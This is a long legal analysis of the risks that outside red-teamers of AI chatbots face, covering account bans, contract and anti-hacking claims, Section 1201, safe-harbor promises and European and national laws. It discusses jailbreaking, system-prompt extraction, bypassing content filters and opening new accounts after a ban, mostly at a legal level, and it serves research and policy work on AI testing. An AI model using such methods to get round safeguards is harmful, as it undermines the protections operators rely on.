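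Freiberger's *A Judge Cut One Man Off From ChatGPT* criticizes the judge for not considering the First Amendment. The order was temporary, and the man's alleged conduct has nothing in common with safety research. But the case gives companies a reason to reject doubtful appeals. If OpenAI restores the wrong account, a victim of the user may sue it, whereas wrongly restricting Mekić's account cost X $1.87 in damages.

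### Two researchers banned on the same day

Suppose OpenAI bans a Dutch doctoral student and an American freelance tester on the same Monday. Both paid for ChatGPT, typed jailbreaks by hand to see whether it would give dangerous medical advice, and kept their transcripts. OpenAI tells them only that they broke its policies and quickly rejects their appeals. The times in the table are rough estimates based on the cases above and the legal deadlines.

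| Time after the ban | The Dutch student | The American freelancer |
|---|---|---|
| First week | Requests her data and a human review from OpenAI's Irish subsidiary | Asks OpenAI for its reasons, which it may not give |
| One month | Should have an answer about her data, perhaps with redactions | May still know nothing more |
| One to two months | Could have an urgent court ruling, if she can pay a lawyer | Could have begun arbitration over her subscription fee |
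| Eight months | Could have a small-claims ruling | Could have a refund |
| Two years or more | Could have an appeal ruling on the redactions | Might benefit from a government case, if anyone brings one |

The student should ask OpenAI which conversations it flagged, what labels or scores it attached to her account, and whether a person made the decision. OpenAI can extend the one-month deadline by two months if her request is complex. If it doesn't answer properly, she can complain for free to the Dutch data protection authority, which would probably pass the complaint to its Irish counterpart. The process could take much longer than her study.

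A Dutch court can act faster. The organization Offlimits summoned xAI and X on February 24, 2026, over sexualized images made with xAI's chatbot Grok. On March 26, the Amsterdam District Court (2026) banned Grok and X from generating and distributing images that undress people in the Netherlands. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom also won an urgent order against Meta in a dispute about the DSA, and Meta appealed the order (Amsterdam Court of Appeal, *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom*, 2026).

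Both groups were acting for many people, and the student would have to show that her own case was urgent. A judge might order OpenAI to preserve her data and give reasons, but would probably be more reluctant to make it reopen an account she had used for jailbreaks.

A small claim is cheaper, and she could bring it herself, as Mekić did. She could ask for a refund and a ruling that OpenAI had broken its contract. She could also try an outside dispute body, but it would have to accept that ChatGPT is an online platform, and OpenAI could ignore its decision.

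The freelancer has fewer ways to find out what happened. Some states, including California, let residents request their personal data from a company, which usually has 45 days to respond. She should check whether her state does, and whether OpenAI's terms let her opt out of arbitration or use a small-claims court. She can report the ban to the FTC or her state's attorney general, but neither has to pursue her case. Her best chance of getting the account back is to persuade someone at OpenAI to review the ban.

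The student's data could help the freelancer do that. If OpenAI's records show that a faulty filter misclassified medical questions, the student can publish what she received, and the freelancer can cite it in a new appeal.

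## What a company can do in law to a researcher who breaks its terms

If a researcher breaks a company's terms in the United States, the company could sue her for breach of contract, accuse her of hacking under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), or claim that she bypassed a digital lock on a copyrighted work. A test can breach the contract without violating the CFAA or the law against bypassing such locks. When a company threatens "legal action" without naming a law, as Midjourney did in its revised terms, the researcher can't tell how serious the risk is.

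### Breach of contract

To win a breach of contract suit in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, a company has to prove that it had a valid contract with the researcher, that it met its own obligations, that she broke a term, and that the breach harmed it. If she typed jailbreaks into a chatbot, the company can usually prove everything except the harm fairly easily, because she clicked to accept the terms, the company supplied the model, and its logs contain her prompts.

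Contract damages compensate a company for its loss but don't punish the other side, and they cover only losses both sides could have foreseen when they made the contract. Suppose a researcher sent 500 forbidden prompts from a paid account. She paid for the answers, so the company may have lost little more than the staff time spent investigating. It could claim far more if it could also recover the revenue lost from customers who left after reading her paper.

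In 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that had scraped posts from X and published reports on hate speech there. X's claims included breach of contract and violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The company blamed CCDH for the loss of advertisers and asked for at least tens of millions of dollars.

Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case in March 2024. X's alleged losses came from advertisers' reactions to the reports, not from the scraping. A company that wants compensation for damage to its reputation normally has to sue for defamation and prove that the statements were false. X hadn't sued for defamation, and Breyer didn't let it recover the same losses as contract damages. He also dismissed the hacking claim because X hadn't shown the kind of loss that the CFAA covers.

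Several civil-liberties groups had urged this result. They argued that companies shouldn't be able to use contract claims to punish criticism, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk's X Corp's Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers*. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, one of those groups, Nayar describes the suit as an attempt to hold CCDH liable for the public controversy over its reports.

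X appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which had heard the case by the beginning of October 2026. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that the judges appeared skeptical. One questioned X's claim for contract damages, and another doubted that CCDH and a second nonprofit could be liable for publishing true information. Judges' questions don't always predict their decision, and no ruling has been reported.

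If Breyer's decision stands, it should help a red-teamer who publishes accurate results, because she is in much the same position as CCDH. But the decision limits the damages a company can recover without making the breach lawful. A company could still claim for direct damage, such as the cost of repairing a service that her script had crashed.

Companies can also write terms that make harm easier to prove. In late 2024, X added a fixed charge of $15,000 for every million posts that someone views or collects in a day in breach of its terms. With this charge, X wouldn't have to trace its losses to particular posts, though a court can refuse to enforce it if it works as a penalty. Under Anthropic's consumer terms, users agree that misuse causes irreparable harm, which makes it easier for the company to ask for an injunction. A researcher would owe no damages under an injunction, but she could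 be in contempt of court if she continued testing.

A company would find it much harder to get an order forbidding a researcher to publish, since American courts rarely ban speech in advance. A researcher who signed a confidentiality agreement to join a testing program is in a weaker position, because she specifically promised to keep quiet.

Even a weak lawsuit can be expensive to defend against. CCDH won in the trial court in less than a year, but it was still defending itself more than three years after X sued. A California law against suits that target speech on public issues let CCDH seek early dismissal of X's state-law claims and recover legal fees on them. A freelance tester might still need to find a lawyer willing to wait for payment.

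### When breaking a rule becomes hacking

The CFAA is mainly a criminal statute, but it also lets companies sue. It applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and obtains information. Congress passed it in 1986, when few people used computers owned by strangers. If "authorization" meant following every rule the computer's owner wrote, OpenAI could make jailbreaking a federal crime by adding a line to its usage policy.

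The Supreme Court rejected a similar reading in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a license plate in a law enforcement database that his department let him use only for police work. The Court held that he hadn't exceeded his authorized access, because he was entitled to obtain the record and his reason for doing so didn't matter. It compared access to a gate that is either up or down, and said a person exceeds her access when she enters a part of the computer that is off limits to her, such as a folder or a database.

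A red-teamer with a valid account resembles Van Buren, because the company lets her send prompts to the model and she sends one for a purpose it forbids. But the Court said in a footnote that it wasn't deciding whether a contract can put information off limits or only a technical barrier can. A company could therefore argue that its usage policy puts certain answers off limits. That argument seems weak, since nearly any workplace rule could be rewritten as a limit on access, and the Court didn't want to make criminals of people who break such rules.

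If a tester tricks a chatbot into showing her another customer's file, she has reached information that her account never entitled her to see. A judge could easily treat that as passing a closed gate, even though she only typed a sentence.

The plaintiffs in *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson, were computer scientists at Northeastern University who wanted to test whether hiring websites discriminated by race or sex. They planned to create accounts for fictitious job seekers and employers, which the sites' terms prohibited. Nobody had threatened to prosecute them, but they feared someone might, and they challenged the CFAA under the First Amendment. Judge John Bates avoided the constitutional question by ruling that their plan wouldn't violate the CFAA. He reasoned that people often don't read a site's terms, which can change at any time, and that private companies shouldn't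 be able to define federal crimes through their terms of service.

Mislove and Wilson's plan was close to what AI testers do, and even included giving false details at sign-up. But a trial court's ruling doesn't bind other judges, and no site had banned the two men.

### Coming back after a ban

The Ninth Circuit's decision in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) is the main reason a banned researcher should be careful about opening another account. Power ran a website that showed people their contacts and messages from several social networks. With its users' permission, it logged in to their Facebook accounts and sent invitations through them. Facebook sent Power a letter telling it to stop and blocked its internet address. Power switched to other addresses and carried on.

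The court held that breaking a website's terms of use doesn't by itself violate the CFAA. Until it received the letter, Power could reasonably have thought that its users' consent was enough. It then knew that Facebook had withdrawn permission, and its users couldn't override that decision. Power also lost under California's computer crime law, and a judge later ordered it to pay Facebook about $80,000.

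A researcher who breaks a usage policy, which applies to all customers, still has an account that the company has chosen to leave open. A company that bans her has told her personally to stay out. If she then returns under another name, she can't plausibly say that she thought she was welcome. Borrowing a colleague's login doesn't solve the problem. In *United States v. Nosal* (2016), the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction of a recruiter who had lost access to his former firm's database and whose associates then used a current employee's password.

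A letter telling someone to stop may not make their access unauthorized if the data is public. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), hiQ had scraped public LinkedIn profiles to predict which employees were likely to quit. LinkedIn told it to stop, but the Ninth Circuit found that hiQ probably hadn't acted without authorization, because anyone with a web browser could see the profiles. This helps few red-teamers, since most chatbots have a login, but a company that offers a chatbot to anonymous visitors might find it harder to accuse one of them of hacking.

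hiQ's success didn't last. Later in 2022 a judge found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, partly by having contractors use fake accounts. The two companies then settled, with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ, which had already more or less gone out of business. Defeating a hacking claim therefore doesn't protect a researcher from a contract claim over the same conduct.

It is uncertain how far *Power Ventures* applies to a banned AI tester. The Ninth Circuit decided it five years before *Van Buren*, and the tester's lawyer could argue that a gate isn't down if the company gives an account to anyone with an email address. The company could answer that it closed the gate to this person and that she got through by hiding who she was. The company probably has the better argument, at least in California.

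A company that sues under the CFAA also generally has to show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. The court in *Power Ventures* counted staff time spent responding to the access, so 40 hours of an engineer's time tracing the new account, at $150 an hour, could count as a $6,000 loss. But in *Van Buren* the Supreme Court described the law as concerned with technological harm, such as damaged files, and X's hacking claim against CCDH failed partly for lack of such harm. A quiet second account that damages nothing may not cause enough loss for a lawsuit. Prosecutors don't have to prove a $5,000 loss for a basic charge of unauthorized access, which normally carries up to a year in prison for a first offense.

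### Copyright law and the request for an AI exemption

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 law, forbids circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Congress was thinking of people who break the encryption on a film, but the software behind a chatbot is probably copyrighted too. A company that wins a Section 1201 lawsuit can choose damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention instead of proving its losses. If a court treated each of 500 jailbreak prompts as a separate act, a tester could owe between $100,000 and $1.25 million.

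Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt certain uses from the ban, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the U.S. Copyright Office. One existing exemption covers good-faith security research. The Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) describes a request for another, which began with Jonathan Weiss's petition to allow research on bias in generative AI.

HackerOne and two policy groups, the Hacking Policy Council and OpenPolicy, asked the Office to also cover research into other harmful outputs, which they called "trustworthiness" research. Academics, including several of Longpre's co-authors, joined them. They argued that companies' account requirements, limits on the number of requests and model safeguards might count as access controls. The security exemption might not protect someone who made a chatbot produce racist answers. They also said that fear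 of Section 1201, as well as of losing an account, was discouraging research. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to stress the value of AI safety research.

The opponents were an association of app developers, the bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs, and a coalition of copyright owners. The disc licensors worried that an exemption for any device running AI would extend to disc players. The copyright owners said nobody had identified a lock that researchers needed to break, and that the real obstacle was the companies' terms of service, which the Copyright Office can't change. They also thought it was too early to make rules for such a new technology.

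Register Shira Perlmutter recommended refusing the exemption, although she called the research valuable and thought it would probably qualify as fair use of any copyrighted software. She first narrowed the request to generative AI that companies run as an online service, since almost all the evidence was about services such as ChatGPT and Midjourney. She then found that Section 1201 wasn't the researchers' obstacle, because a company that disliked a test could close the account with or without that law. She quoted Longpre and colleagues on the limits of legal safe harbors in support.

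She also doubted that the researchers were circumventing anything:

- **Accounts.** A login is a real access control, and hacking into one could violate Section 1201. But most trial courts have held that using a valid password isn't circumvention, even without permission, and the same reasoning covers a researcher who opens a new account after a ban.
- **Rate limits.** A program that waits before sending its next request is obeying the limit, not breaking it. Switching internet addresses didn't appear to be circumvention either, though the evidence on that was thin.
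- **Safeguards.** A lock in the legal sense requires "the application of information, or a process or a treatment" before it opens. A chatbot's filters don't, because an almost unlimited variety of ordinary prompts will get an answer. The system also handles a jailbreak in the same way as any other prompt.

The evidence of harm didn't persuade Perlmutter. Researchers who tested jailbreaks on several chatbots had cut back their work on Baidu's Ernie because repeated attempts led to suspensions, but they hadn't said that Section 1201 deterred them. Reid Southen had opened new Midjourney accounts after his bans, and Perlmutter found no sign that Midjourney had threatened him under Section 1201 for doing so. She accepted that researchers don't need to produce a threatening letter to prove a chilling effect, but thought the lack of any concrete example mattered when the legal risk was doubtful.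 She added that an exemption could backfire by implying that people outside it were breaking the law.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the Register, mostly agreed with her about accounts and rate limits but supported the exemption anyway. Its main example was a system prompt, the hidden instructions a company places before a user's conversation. The NTIA thought that someone who tricks a model into outputting instructions it was trained not to disclose has circumvented an access control, but the Register disagreed.

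The company has a stronger claim in the NTIA's example than in an ordinary jailbreak, because the tester obtains text that a person wrote and the company tried to hide. OpenAI might make the same argument about o1's hidden reasoning, but it would have to show that the reasoning was a copyrighted work, which is doubtful because no person wrote it.

The NTIA also argued that a ban on jailbreaks in a company's terms doesn't make Section 1201 irrelevant, since breaking a contract may have lighter consequences for a researcher than breaking a federal law. That is reasonable, because someone might risk a $20 subscription but not a claim for $100,000. However, neither the NTIA nor the petitioners could name a project that had stopped for this reason, and people who abandon a project out of fear seldom leave a public record.

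The Librarian accepted the Register's advice in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* presented the decision as a defeat, but the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* called the reasoning "actually good news" because it suggests that common testing methods don't violate Section 1201. The center hosts the Hacking Policy Council, so it had a reason to read the decision favorably, but it seems right on this point. An exemption would have lasted three years and covered only people who met its conditions, whereas the Register's reasoning could help anyone who uses the same methods.

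The Register of Copyrights wrote that Section 1201 was "unlikely" to apply to the conduct described to her, but a court could disagree. She also said she wasn't approving of people opening new accounts after a ban. She would have had serious reservations about letting researchers use other people's servers without permission, partly because running a model costs its owner money.

In the next round, now under way, the Copyright Office sorted the requests for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes on October 28, 2026. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) names only one of them, for software repair, so it doesn't show whether anyone has asked again for an AI exemption. Supporters of the proposed classes have until December 7 to submit evidence, opponents until February 22, 2027, and replies are due a month later. A researcher who has dropped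 a project for fear of Section 1201 could supply the kind of example that was missing in 2024, if one of the classes covers her work.

The security research exemption looks likely to be renewed. Blaze and Bellovin's *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201* asked the Copyright Office to keep it, and the Register intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which she will examine again. The renewed exemptions would run until October 2030.

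### One tester and two accounts

Suppose an American tester pays for a chatbot from a California company whose terms forbid jailbreaks. She gets it to write a convincing scam email, which she doesn't send. The company bans her, then sends a letter telling her not to use its services again. A week later she opens a second account with a different email address to finish her study.

| Step | Breach of contract | Anti-hacking law | Section 1201 |
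|---|---|---|---|
| She gets the forbidden output | Probably a breach, with small damages | Weak claim, since her login was valid | Unlikely to apply |
| The company bans her | Nothing new if she stops | Nothing new if she stays out | Nothing new |
| The letter arrives | Nothing new, but a suit is more likely | Nothing new, but she clearly knows she has lost permission | Nothing new |
| She opens a second account | A further breach, and grounds for an injunction | The company's strongest claim | Still unlikely, since the new login is valid |

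After the first test, the company could sue her for breaching its terms, but it would probably spend more on lawyers than it could recover. Her legal position would be worse if the chatbot had revealed another customer's data instead of writing an email.

Neither the ban nor the letter creates new liability. The letter is only the company's view of its rights, and the company may demand more than a court would order, such as a promise never to publish. She should still take the letter seriously, because the company could later use it to prove that she knew she had lost permission. If the company demands that she delete her transcripts, she should talk to a lawyer first. The transcripts are her best evidence, and destroying them when she expects a lawsuit could count against her.

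Opening the second account changes her legal position most, even if she uses it only to ask harmless questions. Under *Power Ventures*, the company can argue that she entered without authorization, and her good conduct afterward wouldn't be a defense to that claim. Yet on the Register's reasoning, opening the account isn't circumvention under Section 1201, so a tester who had read only the Copyright Office's decision could wrongly conclude that coming back was legally safe.

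She would do better to answer the letter, describe the remaining tests and ask for written permission. If the company agreed, she would be authorized again. If it refused, she could publish what she had already found, and another researcher who read her paper could test the chatbot independently. He would face the risks in the first row. But if he only ran her prompts for her, the company could say she was using him to get round the ban.

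### Threats, lawsuits and prosecutions

A company can easily threaten a researcher with legal action, and the researcher may give in before anyone checks whether the claim is sound. AlgorithmWatch ended its Instagram project after what it understood as a threat from Facebook, which denied making one. Some testers may have received threatening letters from AI companies and never mentioned them publicly, so it is unclear how common these threats are.

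No AI company is known to have sued a good-faith tester for red-teaming its model. The closest case may be OpenAI's response to *The New York Times*, which sued it for copyright infringement and used ChatGPT's answers as evidence. In February 2024, when OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss parts of the case, it said the newspaper had paid someone to hack its products. The U.S. Copyright Office found the accusation vague and not clearly linked to Section 1201, but it shows that an AI company may describe adversarial prompting as hacking when the results are used against it.

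In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group that it accused of stealing customers' access keys to its OpenAI-based service, building a tool to get past the content filters, and selling access to others. Its claims included violations of the CFAA and Section 1201. A tester who uses her own account and sells nothing has little in common with that group. Still, Microsoft filed the suit two months after the Register's recommendation, so companies evidently haven't given up on using Section 1201 to protect AI services.

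The lack of lawsuits against testers is reassuring, but it may not reflect the companies' view of the law. Closing an account is faster and cheaper than suing, and suing a safety researcher would draw attention to the flaw she had found. A developer could become more willing to sue if a published jailbreak cost it a lot of money, as the one reported in Claude Fable 5 presumably did when the government's order took the model offline.

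A company can report a tester to the FBI, but only a government prosecutor can bring charges, and the prosecutor can continue even if the company loses interest. There is no known American prosecution of a good-faith AI tester. The Justice Department's policy against charging good-faith security researchers may make one less likely, but it doesn't stop a company from suing.

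## Promises not to sue or prosecute good-faith researchers

A company that wants outsiders to test its products can promise in advance not to bring most legal claims against them, which is called a legal safe harbor. Software companies have long used safe harbors to encourage people to report security flaws, and since 2024 researchers have been asking AI developers to extend them to red-teaming.

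### What a company can give up

GitHub, which hosts software projects, makes fairly complete promises to people who look for flaws through its bug bounty. It says it won't sue them or notify law enforcement over accidental or good-faith violations of the rules. It also treats their research as "authorized" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), drops copyright claims for bypassing its technical protections, and waives its other site policies where they conflict with the bounty.

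The authorization protects a researcher more than the promise not to sue. A prosecutor charging her with unauthorized access would have to prove that she lacked permission, which GitHub has publicly given. Without the waiver, she could follow every bounty rule and still breach the terms of service. *Safe Harbor*, a disclose.io template that anyone may copy, combines the same elements.

GitHub can't make promises for other companies, so if a researcher's work involves another company's product, that company may still sue her. GitHub reduces the risk by giving that company the substance of her report only after it agrees in writing not to take legal action, and her name only with her written permission. If someone sues her anyway, GitHub will make it known that she followed its rules, but it won't pay for her defense.

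Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) excludes systems that a third party owns or runs, even if they have an Anthropic web address. Cathedral's test of Anthropic exploited flaws in other vendors' software, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026). So even if Anthropic had been happy with everything Cathedral did, those vendors could have objected.

It's also unclear how firmly a published promise binds the company. If the company sued anyway, a researcher could argue that she relied on the promise, and American courts sometimes enforce promises for that reason. But she would have to show that she had met the conditions. GitHub reserves the sole right to decide whether a violation was accidental or in good faith, although asking first counts significantly in a researcher's favor.

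| Who could act against a tester | What might protect her | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The AI company | Its own safe harbor | Whether she met the conditions, and whether she keeps her account |
| Another company whose system she reached | That company's safe harbor, if it has one | Tests outside its scope |
| A federal prosecutor | The Justice Department's charging policy | She can't enforce it in court |
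| A state or foreign prosecutor | The company's authorization, or a local law | The answer depends on the place |

### The Justice Department's charging policy

In May 2022 the Justice Department announced a policy that tells federal prosecutors how to decide whether to bring charges under the CFAA. The department has since moved the announcement to an archive of possibly outdated material, but the policy was still in its manual for prosecutors in May 2026 and had not been revised since 2022.

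Under section *9-48.000* of the Department of Justice's manual, a prosecutor should decline a case if the evidence shows that the defendant did good-faith security research and intended to. This is one of eight factors that prosecutors consider, and others include the sensitivity of the system and any threat to national security. The policy fits AI safety research poorly because it covers only security flaws. CyberScoop reports that HackerOne had pressed the department to explain how the policy applies to AI systems, and wrote its own framework when it got no further guidance.

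Another part of the policy probably protects red-teamers better. The department won't charge someone with exceeding her authorized access just because she broke the terms of a web service that is open to the public, including one that lets people register "without human intervention". Most chatbots fit that description. The charge requires that the service used code or configuration, not just a contract, to close off the part of the computer she entered. A prosecutor who followed the policy therefore wouldn't bring this charge against someone for typing jailbreaks into her own account, whether or not she was doing research, but could still charge someone who got into another customer's account.

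The department also says it won't charge people with exceeding authorized access for creating fictional accounts on hiring websites, which would cover the plan in *Sandvig v. Barr*.

A ban can weaken this protection, even if the ban was a mistake. If a company revokes a tester's permission in an "unambiguous written cease and desist" letter that she receives and understands, the department considers her access unauthorized from then on. If she returned under another name, she would have to rely on the good-faith factor, which may not cover her kind of research. The prosecutor would still have to consider whether the case served the department's goals, so a charge over a harmless test seems unlikely.

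Prosecutors must consult the department's computer crime section before they bring CFAA charges. If that section advises against a charge of exceeding authorized access, they need approval from the Deputy Attorney General's office to bring it. These rules can restrain an overeager prosecutor, but a researcher can't invoke them in court because the policy gives defendants no enforceable rights.

The department can also change the policy without asking Congress. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* adds that the policy does not affect state laws or civil lawsuits under the CFAA.

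### Extending the promise to AI research

In 2022, Abdo and colleagues at the Knight First Amendment Institute proposed a safe harbor for journalists and researchers who study social media. As Longpre and colleagues describe the proposal, protection would depend on how people did their research rather than who they were. A freelancer who followed the rules and could justify her actions in court afterward could qualify on the same terms as a professor.

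Longpre and colleagues adapted the idea to AI in 2024. In their model text, a company promises not to "threaten" or bring legal action against anyone doing good-faith research under its disclosure policy. Including threats is sensible because AlgorithmWatch ended its Instagram project over what it took to be a threat, even though there was no lawsuit. The company would also authorize the research under the CFAA, drop claims under Section 1201, and waive conflicting terms.

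In return, the researcher would test only the systems in scope and report flaws promptly. If a flaw exposed other people's data, she would have to stop, report it and delete her copies. She would keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or for as long as publishing them would break the law. Longpre and colleagues consider it most important that the company not be the only judge of whether she acted in good faith.

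This promise would protect a researcher only from civil lawsuits. In some places it can be a crime to ask an image generator for certain illegal pictures, even to test its safeguards, and a company can't give anyone permission to commit a crime. Longpre and colleagues therefore recommended that governments issue guidelines for such tests and, where appropriate, create safe harbors of their own.

More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 asking for these protections. OpenAI had already extended its safe harbor to some academic safety research after reading an early draft of the proposal. But according to *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024), multiple other companies said they wouldn't change their policies until the government compelled them to. The paper blames cautious legal teams, which have little reason to give up legal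 claims voluntarily.

In their memo, they asked Congress to add the major AI services to the proposed Platform Accountability and Transparency Act. Section 9 of that bill would create a safe harbor for research on social media, but it probably doesn't cover those services. A law could bind companies that would never make such a promise voluntarily, and protect researchers if a company later withdrew its promise.

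*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a paper by several of the same researchers and experts from other fields, proposed standard forms for reporting AI flaws, disclosure programs that cover more kinds of flaws and include a safe harbor, and a system for passing reports to every company affected. Such a system is useful because a jailbreak for one model often works on others. But it could also expose a tester to lawsuits from companies that haven't promised not to sue her, unless whoever forwards her report first gets that promise in writing, as GitHub does.

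### HackerOne's opt-in statement

On January 20, HackerOne (2026) announced the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a ready-made text based on these ideas that its customers can adopt. A company that adopts it promises not to sue or report people for good-faith AI research, even if they bypass technical protections, and exempts them from conflicting terms "on a limited basis". If someone else sues a researcher, the company will confirm on request that her work was in good faith, as far as its information allows.

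The statement covers any "unintended outcome" of an AI system, so it closes the main gap in the Justice Department's good-faith factor, at least for lawsuits by the company. It should also make a hacking charge harder to prove, because it authorizes the research.

It is less helpful on timing, because the promise applies to research "reported to us while this program is active". That could leave out someone who publishes her findings without reporting them, or whose test finds nothing to report. The company might also object to a test before she can report it. HackerOne warns in its own guidance that tying protection to terms researchers accept when they submit a report can leave the status of their earlier work uncertain, and the statement's wording creates a similar problem. A careful tester could send the company a short notice before she starts and report her results even if the safeguards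 held.

The statement contains no promise to let researchers publish. It also applies only to systems that the adopting company owns or controls. Suppose a tester finds that a shop's chatbot, which runs on OpenAI's model, gives dangerous advice. The shop's promise would cover her test of the chatbot, but it wouldn't stop OpenAI from complaining about what she did to the model.

New programs on HackerOne get its older safe harbor for security research unless they ask to opt out, but companies have to select the AI version themselves. Once a company has selected it, only HackerOne's staff can turn it off, so the company can't remove it on its own after an embarrassing report.

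Anthropic is a HackerOne customer, but there is no sign that it has adopted the AI statement. Its disclosure program closed in May 2026. The program's record from that month lists the security safe harbor as adopted but has an empty field for the AI version, which might only mean that nobody had filled it in.

### What the developers' own texts cover

*Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) reported that none of seven major developers offered comprehensive protection for outside researchers. Much of its evidence came from the 2024 study, updated with some later changes. It named OpenAI, Cohere and Anthropic as partial exceptions. Cohere allowed "intentional stress testing" of its API but made no explicit legal promise. Anthropic had started to reward people for finding new universal jailbreaks in areas such as biological weapons.

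The table compares the texts of Anthropic and OpenAI with the two models for AI research.

| Text | Model behavior | Publication | Conflicting terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's bounty rules (2026) | Excludes jailbreaks and harmful outputs | After Anthropic's written confirmation | No waiver |
| OpenAI's safety bounty announcement (2026) | Includes some safety flaws; excludes general jailbreaks | Not addressed | Not addressed |
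| HackerOne's AI statement | Includes it | Not addressed | Limited waiver |
| Longpre and colleagues' model text | Includes it | After an agreed period, usually 90 days | Waiver for the research |

Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who follow its bounty rules, but it doesn't declare their work authorized under the CFAA. Its separate disclosure policy excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models". Anthropic invites people in both documents to email it jailbreaks, but someone who does so is telling the company that she broke its usage policy, and the promise not to sue probably doesn't cover her test. Anthropic is unlikely to sue a person who is trying to help it, but she would be relying on its goodwill.

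OpenAI has gone further since the Stanford brief. In March 2026, it opened a public bounty for safety problems that aren't ordinary security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). For example, it accepts attacks in which someone else's text hijacks a user's AI agent, if they work at least half the time. It also accepts model outputs that reveal proprietary information about reasoning, so the kind of finding OpenAI tried to stop with its o1 warnings could now earn a reward.

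The same bounty covers ways to evade a suspension or ban. Testers most need clear permission for this work, because returning after a ban gives a company its strongest hacking claim. Neither the bounty announcement nor OpenAI's disclosure policy contains a promise not to sue, and the policy refers researchers to the bounty page for detailed rules. Before testing whether OpenAI can keep a banned user out, a researcher should check that the current rules authorize the test and ask in writing if they are unclear.

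OpenAI's public safety bounty excludes general jailbreaks, but the company sometimes runs private programs for particular dangers. OpenAI says that testers accepted into its biology program sign a nondisclosure agreement. They have permission to look for dangerous flaws but might not be free to tell the public what they find. It is reasonable to keep secret a working prompt that gets a model to help with a biological weapon. An agreement that also stopped testers from saying that the safeguards had failed would be harder to defend.

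OpenAI's original bounty for ordinary security flaws was more open to publication. When it began in 2023, the company aimed to authorize publication within 90 days of a report, according to SiliconANGLE (2023).

A small change in wording can also narrow a promise. IBM (2025) adopted almost the same definition of good-faith security research as the Justice Department, but requires researchers to avoid harm to "individuals, the public, and IBM". A company could argue that an accurate but embarrassing report had harmed it. IBM may have meant only damage to its systems, but researchers would be safer if IBM said so.

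Since February 2025, researchers have gained a standard text that covers model behavior and a public OpenAI program that accepts some safety flaws. Anthropic still makes no matching promise to people who test jailbreaks on Claude without an invitation. OpenAI's promise for academic safety research was broader, but Klyman and colleagues found its scope unclear.

### The European code and national laws

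In July 2025 the European Commission published the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a voluntary code that helps developers show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter has the strongest protection for outside testers that major developers have accepted. Companies that sign it agree to give independent external evaluators free access to their most capable models, and not to take legal or technical retaliation against them for testing the models or publishing the results.

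The evaluators must meet conditions much like those in a bug bounty. They may not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, create a serious danger to the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, but the company normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days. Neither Anthropic's bounty rules nor HackerOne's statement sets such a limit.

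OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. The main uncertainty is who counts as an evaluator. Companies publish criteria and choose among applicants, so someone who tests a model through an ordinary subscription may not be protected. The code also isn't a contract with the researcher, so she might have trouble enforcing the promise in court if a company retaliated against her. She could still complain to the Commission's AI Office.

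Some countries protect security researchers by law, which is stronger protection than a prosecutor's policy because a defendant can rely on the law in court. Since 2023, Belgium has protected people who look for vulnerabilities without the owner's permission if they intend no harm, do only what is necessary to prove the flaw, and report it quickly to the owner and the national cybersecurity center. They also need the center's consent to publish.

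Portugal added a similar exemption to its cybercrime law in December 2025. The researcher must report the flaw immediately, seek no financial gain beyond normal professional pay, and delete the data she obtained no later than ten days after the fix. The exemption could protect a salaried security tester as well as a volunteer.

The United Kingdom's Computer Misuse Act was written in 1990 without a defense for good-faith research. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at adding one. A month earlier, the government had proposed letting authorized developers and child-protection groups test whether AI models can produce images of child sexual abuse, a kind of test that a company can't make lawful by itself.

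The Belgian and Portuguese laws concern vulnerabilities in computer systems, so it is unclear whether they cover a test that only gets a chatbot to say something harmful. They also might not protect a researcher in Brussels from a contract claim in California.

### Whether safe harbors lead to more reports

There is reasonable evidence that legal fears affect security researchers. In a survey published in 2016 by a group convened by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, 60% of researchers cited the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a company to disclose a flaw. The survey only measured what researchers said they might do, so it doesn't show whether they report more flaws after a company promises not to sue.

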